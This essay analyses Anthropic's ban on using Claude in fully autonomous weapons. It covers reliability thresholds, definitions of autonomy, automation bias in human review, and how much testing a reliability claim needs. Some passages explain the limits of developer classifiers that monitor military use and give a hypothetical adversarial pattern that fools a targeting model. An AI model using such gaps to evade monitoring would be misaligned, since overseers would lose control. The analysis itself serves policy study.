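It is easier to say that a model falls short than to say when it will be good enough. If Claude mistook one car in five for a tank, nobody would need to agree on a level or a comparator before keeping it out of weapons. Amodei's sentence could therefore be true, and even obvious, with most of the table empty. But the empty entries begin to matter as models improve, and because Anthropic had never tested Claude for this use, it could not say how far short Claude fell.

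### A specimen clause

The following illustrative clause fills in all ten parts. Neither side has proposed it, and its names and figures are invented.

> This clause covers Model M, version 1, as the component that selects targets in Vehicle V, with the sensors, software, weapon and crew training listed in the annex. The vehicle selects and attacks enemy tanks, with no human approving each attack, inside an area and during hours that a commander has set. It operates in open desert, by day and by night, with civilian traffic, ambulances, friendly vehicles and surrendering crews present, and against an enemy who uses decoys and jamming. The tester is a laboratory that both parties appoint and neither controls, and it keeps its test scenarios secret from both. It measures (a) wrongful attacks per 10,000 encounters with people or vehicles that the law of war protects, or with friendly forces,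 and (b) the share of genuine targets that the vehicle attacks. It compares the results with those of trained tank crews who face the same encounters with the same sensor images and the same time to decide. To pass, the vehicle must score no more than half the crews' rate on (a), and in no case more than 2 per 10,000, and at least nine-tenths of the crews' share on (b). The tester must establish each result with 95 per cent confidence, separately for day, night, decoys and jamming. Within 30 days of a pass, the developer permits this task with this system, but every other prohibited use remains prohibited. The permission ends after 12 months, or earlier if anyone changes the model or anything in the annex. A wrongful attack in service suspends the permission until the tester has reviewed the case.

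This clause would let the Department and Anthropic find out whether Vehicle V had passed, though they could still have good reasons not to sign it.

The comparator depends on which crews take the test. Rested volunteers on a range make fewer mistakes than frightened soldiers in their third week of fighting, so a comparison with the volunteers sets a harder standard for the machine. Critics of autonomous weapons may consider that standard appropriate. The level can be disputed too. It limits only the rate per encounter, so a humanitarian organisation might ask for a limit on total deaths, and a commander might answer that no army can promise one.

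The measure leaves out much of what the law requires. International humanitarian law prohibits attacks directed at civilians, which a tester can count. It also prohibits attacks on lawful targets when the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Two conscientious officers can disagree about whether destroying a tank was worth the risk to the family in the house behind it, so the tester would have no right answer to score against. The clause avoids this problem by leaving bystanders killed by the blast out of the count.

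A lawyer might refuse to sign for that reason alone. Tech Policy Press' *The Problem With AI in War Is Much Bigger Than Anthropic's Fight* criticises both parties for overlooking that this law binds them whatever they think of Claude's safety. A pass would remove the developer's objection, but the weapon would still have to be lawful, and Wittes doubts that fully autonomous weapons would currently pass the military's legal review.

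Anthropic would probably want to add a separate condition requiring the guardrails Amodei mentioned, such as an off switch outside the chain of command. The Department would probably reject the ninth part whatever the figures were, because the supplier would still decide whether to give permission.

### How aviation sets its bar

Aircraft regulators have written thresholds of this kind for decades. Under the European guidance AMC 25.1309, engineers sort every possible failure of an airliner's systems by its worst effect, and the worse the effect, the rarer the failure has to be. A "catastrophic" failure is one that would kill many people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. American rules use nearly the same scale. For software, American and European regulators both accept the industry standard DO-178C (2011), whose five levels normally correspond to the same classes.

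| Worst effect of the failure | Highest accepted probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives the developer must meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10,000,000 | B | 69 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No effect on safety | No limit | E | 0 |

The guidance traces the strictest figure to the safety record of existing airliners, which historically had about one serious accident per million flight hours. Failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours, and regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave one in a billion per flight hour for each. The guidance calls the figure of a hundred arbitrary, but engineers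 still use the resulting level.

Aircraft certification also specifies most of the other things a checkable threshold needs. The approval covers one design, and significant changes need a new approval. American law sets the consequence of passing, since the Federal Aviation Administration must issue the certificate once it finds that a design meets the standards. Anthropic has not promised to allow the use of its models in autonomous weapons once they meet a threshold.

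The software column would be much harder to apply to Claude. DO-178C has no failure rate for software because its drafters did not trust the available methods of estimating one. Instead, developers must show that they built the program with enough care. At level A, they must trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and test every condition on which the program's decisions depend. For 30 of the 71 objectives, someone who did not do the work must check it. A language model has no line of code for sparing ambulances, and whatever it has learned about them is spread across billions of parameters. An inspector would therefore have to rely mainly on how it performs in tests, which is the kind of evidence the drafters chose not to depend on for aviation's most critical software. Simmons-Edler and colleagues find the same gap in military certification, whose procedures were developed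 for conventional systems and offer little guidance on how to measure AI.

Written figures have not always protected passengers. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS, an automatic flight-control function on its 737 MAX, as only a "major" failure in normal flight because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights whose crews could not regain control, and 346 people died. Boeing had misjudged how pilots would respond, and a weapon's developer could similarly misjudge the soldiers who are supposed to supervise it.

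### Reasons to leave the bar vague

Aviation regulators could derive their figure from a long record of accidents. Nobody has a comparable record for weapons run by language models, so a number chosen now might turn out to be far too strict or far too lax. The weapon that the clause would cover may not even exist. Wittes points out that the US military does not use fully autonomous weapons, and he suspects that the dispute is, for now, largely or entirely hypothetical.

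Secrecy is another reason, because an enemy who learned that a weapon had passed by day and failed under jamming would know to jam it. Wood and colleagues had to make educated guesses about some of the military systems they describe because so much about them is classified. But a secret threshold can still be checked if a tester with the right clearance can apply it. The Department already runs its own tests on new Claude models, and it and Anthropic could keep the figures in a classified annex and publish only the result. The public would then have to trust the tester, but that is better than having to trust Anthropic or the Department.

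A published measure also gives people an incentive to improve the score without improving the weapon. Gupta and Reddie raise this problem about American rules that used computing power as a stand-in for danger. A 2023 executive order singled out models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but developers can build dangerous systems with far less.

Gupta and Reddie use US export rules to show what happens when nobody has defined the danger. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a framework restricting exports of advanced chips and models. Within four months it announced that it would rescind the framework, citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy. In December the administration allowed sales of powerful chips to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie argue that officials could change course without producing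 any evidence because they had never defined the "weaponization" they wanted to prevent, and the debate turned to trade. A new president had also taken office, which probably explains much of the reversal. Still, the rules were reversed even though they were full of exact numbers, which help a restriction last only if the parties agree on the harm they represent.

The weapons ban has the opposite defect, since Amodei named the harm but gave no number. Without a number, a developer that intends to lift such a ban when its models are ready can say "not yet" about each new model, but so can one that never intends to lift it, or one that is holding out for a better contract. The customer can't tell them apart. Hegseth took the least charitable view of Anthropic, saying that its "true objective" was "to seize veto power" over military operations. A written threshold would probably not have satisfied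 him, since he wanted no restrictions beyond the law, but it would have given Anthropic something to show everyone else.

People who want the ban to last have as much reason to dislike a vague threshold. If Anthropic never defined "reliable enough", it could declare next year that Claude meets the standard, and nobody could prove otherwise. Developers do loosen their own rules. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) describes the safety policy Anthropic released on 24 February, the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum, as weaker than the previous version and broad enough to allow many interpretations.

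The arguments for leaving a threshold vague apply mainly to its level. It may well be too early to choose between a limit of two wrongful attacks per 10,000 encounters and a limit of twenty. But Anthropic could already say which task it would consider first, what it would count as an error, who it would accept as a tester and whether a pass would end the ban. It could also set a date by which the parties must agree on the level, and name someone to decide if they can't. This is probably easiest now, because neither side knows yet which figure would suit it. If a developer won't settle even those points, its customer has good reason to assume that it doesn't intend to lift the ban.

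## Where the restricted use begins

The ban applies until a model reaches the capability threshold for lifting it, and until then someone has to be able to tell whether the customer is complying. Suppose Claude ranks forty vehicles in a drone's video by military value, and seconds later a second drone destroys the top-ranked vehicle. Anthropic's weapons ban allows this if an officer read the ranking and ordered the strike, but not if software passed the ranking straight to the second drone. Claude's output and the wreckage are the same in both cases.

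The ban can be checked only if it depends on a fact that leaves a trace, such as an entry in a log, a software setting or the location of the computer that runs the model. Otherwise customers who want to comply can't be sure they are doing so, and nobody can detect deliberate violations.

### Three places to draw the line

The most widely cited definition of an autonomous weapon is in Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It classes a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons whose operator watches and can call off an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks rather than a model of tank.

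The Directive forbids neither kind, and uses the distinction mainly to decide which weapons need extra approval from senior officials. It also doesn't require a "human in the loop", according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) by Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the Directive. His office left those words out on purpose. The Directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander can exercise before launch.

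Amodei's definition seems narrower. In the February statement, Anthropic described fully autonomous weapons as ones that "take humans out of the loop entirely", so that a machine both chooses the target and attacks it. For example, when more missiles approach a ship than the operator of its Phalanx gun can track, the operator can switch the gun to an automatic mode in which it picks its own targets. The gun is therefore an autonomous weapon under the Directive, but probably not a fully autonomous one under Amodei's definition, because the operator is still there to supervise it.

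Amodei did not specify where the loop begins. If it includes the commander who orders the launch, every weapon has a human in the loop and the ban forbids nothing. If it begins after launch, the ban covers a type of missile that pilots have fired since the 1980s. This missile flies some distance, switches on a seeker and destroys the radar it finds, even if that radar is on the roof of a school.

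Horowitz gave the school example in an interview with Jordan Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. He agreed with Anthropic that large language models were not ready for weapons, but complained that nobody knows what the company means by "fully autonomous weapons". Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, find no accepted standard or benchmark for deciding objectively whether a weapon is fully autonomous.

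Anthropic could borrow the Directive's definition, but its customer, the Department, could then change what the ban covers by revising that definition. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Department to update the Directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

OpenAI bases its boundary on where the model runs. Under the deal described in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), its models run only in the cloud and never on "edge devices", computers in the field such as the one inside a drone. OpenAI argues that the deal cannot produce a fully autonomous weapon because such a weapon would need a model on board. This boundary is much easier to observe than a human's part in a decision, since an inspector can find out where a model is installed without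 having to determine what anyone was thinking.

Horowitz is "reasonably sympathetic" to it, given current technology. He reasons that a weapon nobody supervises will generally have no data link, so it can't reach a model in the cloud. But a data link can carry orders from a computer as well as from a person. CSIS's Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that software which combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and decides when to strike would meet the Directive's test for an autonomous weapon, whether it ran inside a munition or commanded one from elsewhere. They want the US military to adopt autonomy faster, so they have no obvious motive to stretch the definition.

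OpenAI's red line forbids using its technology to "direct" autonomous weapons. A model on a server could direct a drone for as long as the two stayed connected, so keeping models off drones prevents only one way of crossing the red line.

### Three hard cases

The table applies each boundary to three weapons that already exist or are easy to imagine.

| Case | Directive 3000.09 | Amodei's definition | OpenAI's cloud boundary |
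|---|---|---|---|
| A missile that picks among ships | Semi-autonomous if an operator selected that flotilla, autonomous if it may attack any ship of a certain type | Unclear, because a person launched it but nobody takes part afterwards | Rules out a model on board |
| A drone that finishes its attack after losing contact | Semi-autonomous if an operator chose the target, autonomous if the drone can choose another | Probably allowed in the first case, unclear in the second | Rules out a model on board |
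| An operator who approves a target every few seconds | Semi-autonomous | Allowed | Allows a model in the cloud to propose the targets |

The same missile can fall on either side of the Directive's line, depending on the order its crew received, so an inspector would have to read the order as well as examine the missile. Even that may not be enough if the targets move. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation, spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The Directive doesn't make clear whether the swarm may hunt them down one by one, which would require it to identify on its own which tanks belonged to the original formation.

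The Directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons is also broad enough to include "fire and forget" missiles, which find their target after launch. They qualify if crews follow tactics that make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. If a ferry sails into view instead, nobody can call the missile back, but it still counts as semi-autonomous.

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the connection between a drone and its pilot. Some Ukrainian drones can now fly the last kilometre and strike without that connection. If the pilot had already picked the target, the Directive treats this as guidance. Amodei would probably accept it too, since he called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy. OpenAI's boundary is stricter, because the drone would need to carry OpenAI's model on board.

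The drone crosses the Directive's line if it can choose a new target from a stored list when the first one disappears. Investigators can find it hard to establish afterwards whether a drone did this. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones that attacked retreating forces in Libya without a data connection to their operators. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this. To settle the matter, an investigator would need to know what an operator had selected before the connection ended.

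Analysts disagree about whether anyone has fielded a fully autonomous drone. Just Security treats Russia's V2U as one that can reportedly carry out a whole attack without an operator. CSIS says no one has yet achieved true onboard autonomy from start to finish, but calls the V2U "fully autonomous" in the next sentence.

Inspecting a drone's hardware can show what it is able to do, but not whether it has been put to a restricted use, because a military can choose to use less autonomy than the drone has. Anduril's Altius drones can carry out an entire mission themselves, according to Just Security, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to decide whether to attack. A change in settings or standing orders might be enough to make the use a restricted one.

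In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require autonomous weapons to record their target-selection data and logic. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) adds that human operators would have to be able to supervise and stop the weapons. With such records, an inspector could tell whether an officer had approved the strike on the first of the forty vehicles, though a developer would still need the military's permission to see them.

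### The 99 per cent weapon

All three boundaries allow an operator to approve a target every few seconds, which at five seconds each is 720 an hour. Critics of the red line argue that a weapon which is 99 per cent autonomous hardly differs in practice from a fully autonomous one. Software finds the vehicles, identifies them, ranks them, chooses a weapon for each and plots its route. A person then presses a button, but the same vehicles would be destroyed without that step. A developer that forbids automating only the last 1 per cent can keep its red line while its model carries out nearly all of the killing process.

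The argument depends on the operator almost never changing the outcome. A log of approvals can't prove this. If 998 of 1,000 proposals are correct, a perfect reviewer refuses only two, but a careless one might also refuse two at random. To tell them apart, the Department could insert known errors among the proposals during exercises and count how many the operators catch. Airport security does something similar by adding fake images of weapons to baggage scans.

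The human step also makes it harder for a ruler to use force without many people's cooperation, which was Amodei's main fear about drone armies. A test of accuracy would not measure this. An operator who approves every strike on an enemy tank might still refuse to fire on protesters at home. But if one person can approve 720 targets an hour, a ruler needs far fewer willing people than before, so the 99 per cent weapon keeps only a weak form of this check.

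### Too unreliable to give advice?

Anthropic acknowledges that its models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that they are therefore also too unreliable for decision-support systems, which propose targets for a human to approve. She reasons that Claude selects targets in both cases, and that human approval adds little protection because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice more than it deserves.

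She also writes that generative AI is often accurate only about half the time. She doesn't tie that figure to a particular model or task, so it is little evidence of how well Claude would pick targets. She doesn't need the figure for her argument, since Anthropic has already granted the first premise.

The second premise is true of only some decision support. Wood and colleagues separate software that processes intelligence from software that recommends targets. Claude might translate intercepted messages for an analyst, who can have a linguist check the important ones. When Claude ranks vehicles for attack, though, it makes much the same judgement as it would inside an autonomous weapon.

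That leaves the human reviewer, and psychologists have tested how well people catch a computer's mistakes. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch gauges in a simulated cockpit. All the students had instruments that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, its users noticed it 59 per cent of the time, while students with no aid noticed 97 per cent of the same events. When the aid recommended an action that the instruments showed was wrong, its users followed the recommendation about 65 per cent of the time.

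Trained professionals also follow wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they were told was an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The radiologists graded about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced graded 20 per cent correctly, the moderately experienced 25 per cent and the most experienced 46 per cent. They might have made some of those mistakes unaided, but the wrong suggestions clearly made their grading worse.

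Neither experiment involved weapons. A soldier has more at stake than a student in a simulator and may therefore be more careful, but often has less time and worse images than a radiologist.

The best reply to Khlaaf is that even poor reviewers catch some errors. Let e be the share of the model's proposals that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and T the highest acceptable rate of wrongful attacks. An autonomous weapon must satisfy e ≤ T. With a reviewer, the requirement is e(1 − c) ≤ T, so the model's error rate can be as high as T/(1 − c).

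Suppose T is 2 per 10,000. The model can then make up to 2.5 errors per 10,000 if reviewers catch errors as often as the least experienced radiologists did, about 3.7 if they match the most experienced, and 20 if they catch nine errors in ten. Some models would therefore be accurate enough to advise but not to act, so Khlaaf's conclusion follows strictly only if reviewers catch nothing. But if real reviewers resemble the radiologists, the range of error rates that allows advising but not acting is narrow. To defend its position on target recommendations, Anthropic would have to show that Claude falls within that range, which requires figures for both e and c.

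The value of c may also fall as the model improves, because someone who has seen no mistake in 5,000 proposals has little reason to study the next one closely. A reviewer who sees only Claude's summary, and not the video, has no independent evidence to check it against.

Horowitz shares part of Khlaaf's worry, but he sees greater danger among senior leaders than among soldiers in the field. Soldiers have training, procedures and a strong interest in weapons that work. Senior leaders may have none of that training when they consult a dashboard such as the Maven Smart System, which gathers intelligence for commanders and may come to recommend courses of action. None of the three boundaries would stop a general from trusting such recommendations too much.

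A developer that took these arguments seriously could write a standard for human review into the ban. It could treat a weapon as fully autonomous if its reviewers have less than a stated time for each target, or catch less than a stated share of planted errors. The 99 per cent weapon would then be banned, and a tester could show why. The Department would probably object that a supplier was dictating how fast soldiers may fight.

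### What the developer can see

Even a clear boundary does not help a developer that cannot see which side its customer is on. Anthropic can enforce its limits on Claude Gov only through a contract, and Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the company cannot view the Department's prompts. If an officer asked Claude to rank forty vehicles, Anthropic would not know about the question or whether anyone had reviewed the answer.

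Anthropic would have to rely on what the Department, a contractor or a journalist told it, and asking can backfire. Michael used an Anthropic executive's comment to a software vendor about a military operation as part of his case for the designation. According to Lin, the record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or something else.

Anthropic's lack of access to deployed models also helped it in court, where Lin treated it as evidence against the charge of sabotage. A developer with enough access to enforce its own ban would have found that charge harder to answer. Greater ability to monitor and block uses helps a developer hold the customer to the contract, but it also gives the customer more reason to fear the developer.

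OpenAI claims to have much more control. It runs its own safety software alongside the models, keeps "full discretion" over it, and has engineers and researchers with security clearances working with the Department. It says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, partly by running and updating classifiers. If that is accurate, the Department let OpenAI have more technical control than Anthropic ever had over Claude Gov.

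A classifier of this kind can examine a model's inputs and outputs, so it could probably flag a request to rank vehicles for attack. It could not determine from the ranking whether an officer would review it or software would send it straight to a drone, because that happens after the model has answered. OpenAI's cleared staff might find out if the Department showed them the rest of the system. In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei dismissed the safety layer as "safety theater", a phrase Khlaaf has since applied to Anthropic. He was a competitor who had just lost the Department's business, and the memo is not evidence of how the software performs. But OpenAI has an interest too, and its announcement included no figures for how many forbidden uses its classifiers miss. Outsiders cannot yet check its claim that it can verify the Department's conduct.

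The June memorandum may also limit what OpenAI can do with its software. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), departments must ensure that no company can, without prior approval, "disable, degrade, or modify" an AI system that American troops depend on. OpenAI could argue that the Department gave its approval when it signed the deal. But if an updated classifier refused requests that the previous version had allowed, OpenAI might consider the update routine maintenance, while the Department could say it degraded the system.

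## How much testing a reliability claim needs

The specimen clause for Vehicle V allowed at most 2 wrongful attacks per 10,000 encounters, and the tester had to show this with 95 per cent confidence. A short calculation gives the smallest number of trials that could show compliance with this or any other limit.

### From a clean record to a failure rate

Let p be the share of encounters in which a weapon fails, and assume for now that the outcome of one encounter has no bearing on the next. The weapon gets through one encounter without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n of them with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The tester wants n to be so large that a weapon with a failure rate of p or worse would have a clean record no more than 5 per cent of the time:

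(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, so n is roughly 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It takes 2,995 clean trials to show that a weapon fails less than once in 1,000 encounters, and almost 300,000 to show that it fails less than once in 100,000. Vehicle V would need about 15,000. The clause requires separate results by day, by night, against decoys and under jamming, so the total is about 60,000 if each trial counts towards only one of these conditions.

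A weapon at or over the limit would pass the test at most one time in twenty. This does not mean that a weapon that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough.

If the weapon fails once, the test can continue, but it needs more trials. The tester must then count the chance that a weapon exactly at the limit would fail once as well as the chance that it would not fail at all. Together these chances are about e<sup>−m</sup>(1 + m), where m is the expected number of failures (n × p). This total falls to 5 per cent when m is 4.74, so the requirement rises from 3/p to about 4.7/p trials. It rises again with each further failure.

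| Failures seen | Trials needed for a limit of 1 in 1,000 | For 2 in 10,000 | For 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 15,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 23,700 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 31,500 | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 52,600 | 1,050,000 |
| 10 | 17,000 | 84,800 | 1,700,000 |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. A tester who plans for 3,000 trials, sees a failure and then extends the test to 4,700 will pass a weapon whose failure rate is at the limit about 7.6 per cent of the time.

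Eide and Holt's rules for service robots, which allow one staff intervention in 400 supervised hours, require less testing than this. At 95 per cent confidence, a robot that needed help once in that time could have a true intervention rate almost five times the limit. Showing with the same confidence that the true rate is within the limit would take 1,200 hours with no intervention, or about 1,900 with one. A care home may reasonably accept less confidence, since it can withdraw permission from a robot that delivers meals badly before anyone comes to much harm.

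A test can also reject a good weapon. If the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 encounters, a weapon that fails once in 2,000 is twice as good as required, yet it has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. Giving it an 80 per cent chance of passing would take about 19,400 trials, with up to 12 failures allowed. A customer who agrees to the 3,000-trial test in effect accepts a much stricter limit than the written one, because a weapon must fail no more than about once in 13,400 encounters to have an 80 per cent chance of passing.

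Showing that a weapon is too unreliable takes far fewer trials than showing that it is reliable enough. If the limit is 1 failure in 1,000, two failures in the first 100 trials are strong evidence that a weapon exceeds it, because a weapon at the limit would fail that often in fewer than one in 200 sets of 100 trials. If Anthropic had tested Claude for this use, a hundred well-made scenarios would very probably have exposed a model that chose wrongly one time in twenty, and Amodei could have supported "not reliable enough" with a number.

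When test evidence is limited, the result depends on which side has the burden of proof. One failure in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of 1 in 180 or 1 in 39,000. If the limit fell between those rates, neither Anthropic nor the Department could prove from that test whether the weapon met it. The specimen clause requires proof that the weapon is under the limit, which suits a cautious developer but means the customer must run a great many trials.

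### What it took to show that driverless cars are safer

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), published by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this arithmetic to driverless cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were no deadlier. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

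To show that a fleet is 20 per cent safer than human drivers, a tester would have to distinguish the fleet's 0.87 deaths per 100 million miles from the human drivers' 1.09. The same hundred cars would have to drive for about 500 years to give the tester an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Testing for more common harms takes far fewer miles.

| Harm | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed to show a rate no higher | Miles needed to show a rate 20 per cent lower |
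|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

If the cars were only 5 per cent less deadly than human drivers, the required test distance would rise from 11 billion miles to 215 billion. Machines that are only slightly better than people are therefore the hardest to certify, and a threshold for lifting restrictions set at "as good as a trained soldier" would put weapons in that range. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving alone before releasing their cars.

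Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has driven enough to answer part of the question. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They were in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 human drivers would have been in. Over the full distance, that is roughly 180 crashes instead of more than 1,000. Crashes that caused a serious injury or a death were 95 per cent less frequent.

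Waymo's mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure applies only to a fleet that has killed nobody. Waymo does not yet compare deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Waymo could show the reduction in injuries because injuries are common and the difference was large.

Outsiders can check Waymo's claim because it concerns crashes after which someone reported an injury, and they can count those. Federal rules require operators of automated vehicles to report such crashes, whoever was at fault. Waymo publishes the identifier of each report, along with the miles its cars have driven, so that researchers can redo the calculations.

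The human baseline took more work. Waymo's researchers used police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where its taxis operate, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where the taxis drive most. They also raised the human injury figure, because about 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, which critics could dispute, the reduction would still be about three-quarters.

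The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety made its own comparison, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81 per cent, almost the same as Waymo's figure. For all crashes that a person would normally report to the police, the reduction was 68 per cent overall but 35 per cent in San Francisco. The researchers had to decide which crashes belonged in that category, and they kept 22 per cent of 736 crashes on public roads involving several companies' automated cars.

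IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because the law requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, and Waymo's competitors do not volunteer theirs. Outsiders can count the competitors' crashes but can't tell whether the number is high or low for the distance driven.

### Which of these exist for weapons

On a test range, testers can count wrongful attacks because they decided which dummies stand for civilians. Counting them in a war is much harder, because the attacker may never learn who was in a targeted building and both sides have reasons to misreport who was there.

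A human baseline is even harder to find. Armies investigate some wrongful strikes, but they do not routinely count how often soldiers saw a civilian and held their fire, so an error rate cannot be calculated. The specimen clause addresses this by having tank crews judge the same encounters as the machine. Suppose the crews judge 15,000 encounters and make six wrongful attacks, or 4 per 10,000. Their true rate could still be anywhere from about 1.5 to 8.7 per 10,000, so "half the crews' rate" could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 4.4. At 200 encounters a day, even this imprecise estimate would take a crew 75 days. Kalra and Paddock's mileage figures would be higher if they had not treated the human rate as known exactly.

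Armies also have no equivalent of the federal crash reports. The Senate committee's draft bill would require targeting records. These could help an investigator with access to them, but outside researchers could not repeat the analysis, as they can with Waymo's files.

Waymo collected its evidence on public roads, after its own safety review had concluded that the cars were ready. A ban on fully autonomous weapons prevents anyone from collecting equivalent evidence, so a developer that required a battlefield record before lifting the ban could never lift it. The Department could partly solve this problem by having Claude choose targets during exercises or operations without being connected to a weapon, and recording what it would have attacked. Anthropic's ban would probably allow that. The record would show where Claude and the soldiers disagreed, but someone would still have to determine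 who was right in each case.

Waymo's total also combines many versions of its software and hardware, because the data for each version alone would support much weaker conclusions. This is a reasonable compromise for a taxi service with a long record, but a lifting threshold has to apply to a named version of the model. If the tester needed a year to stage 60,000 encounters in the desert, the version that passed would be several generations old by the end of the test.

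### Why 3/p is only a minimum

The rule of three assumes that each trial is a fresh draw from the situations the weapon will meet. Tests of AI models seldom come close to this. METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do unaided, gives an example on its regularly updated page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Of the software tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

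If a targeting model responds similarly each time it runs the same scenario, repeating the scenario adds little information. A tester could run 100 scenarios 30 times each and report 3,000 clean trials. But if 2 per cent of possible scenarios defeated the model every time, a random sample of 100 would miss them all about 13 per cent of the time, regardless of the repeats. With 100 clean scenarios, the tester can rule out a share of such scenarios only if it is above about 3 per cent.

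Even a large sample can give the wrong error rate if its mix of situations differs from the war's. Suppose a weapon makes one wrongful attack per 10,000 encounters in familiar surroundings and one per 100 in unfamiliar ones. If unfamiliar surroundings make up 1 per cent of the test, the overall rate is about 2 per 10,000, which is Vehicle V's limit. If they make up 20 per cent of the war, the same weapon's rate rises to about 21 per 10,000. More trials with the test's mix would not reveal this, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the lower rate.

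An enemy can make this mismatch as bad as possible. For example, a certain pattern of tape on a van's roof might make the model misclassify the van as a rocket launcher. If the pattern turned up by chance only once in a million encounters, random trials would almost never reveal it, but an enemy who found it could put it on every ambulance in a city to provoke outrage. No number of random trials gives a limit on the failure rate against someone who chooses the inputs. A tester can hire people to attack the model and report how long they took to break it, but the result depends on their skill, and no formula like 3/p gives the amount of testing needed.

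Copies of one model also tend to fail together. Suppose each of a thousand drones has a one in 1,000 chance of misjudging an encounter. If their errors are independent, about one drone will err, and the chance that ten or more do is about one in ten million. If they all carry the same model and meet the same confusing vehicle, there may be a one in 1,000 chance that every drone errs at once. The average error rate is the same in both cases, so both meet a limit on that rate equally well, but a commander would not consider them equally good. Soldiers' mistakes are not independent either, because they share training and prejudices, but soldiers don't all interpret the same picture in exactly the same way.

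Every calculation so far has assumed that the tester correctly identifies failures. But people who build tests get many answers wrong, even where the rules are written down. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used a test in which a model handles airline customers' requests. Earlier researchers had found faults in 24 of the test's 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so the study kept only the other 26. The models' accuracy improved markedly on the cleaned version.

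Targeting rules are less exact than an airline's refund policy, so two trained officers may agree that a vehicle is a tank but disagree about whether its crew is surrendering. If experts disagree about one scenario in 100, a tester cannot measure an error rate of 2 in 10,000 across all scenarios, because the disputed cases outnumber the errors by 50 to one. The tester can discard the disputed scenarios, but would then be testing the weapon only on the easy ones.

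### Accuracy and reliability in recent models

Most published scores for language models give the share of tasks a model completes, often after a single attempt at each. To measure reliability separately, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the 26 airline tasks and on 165 general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and running code. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

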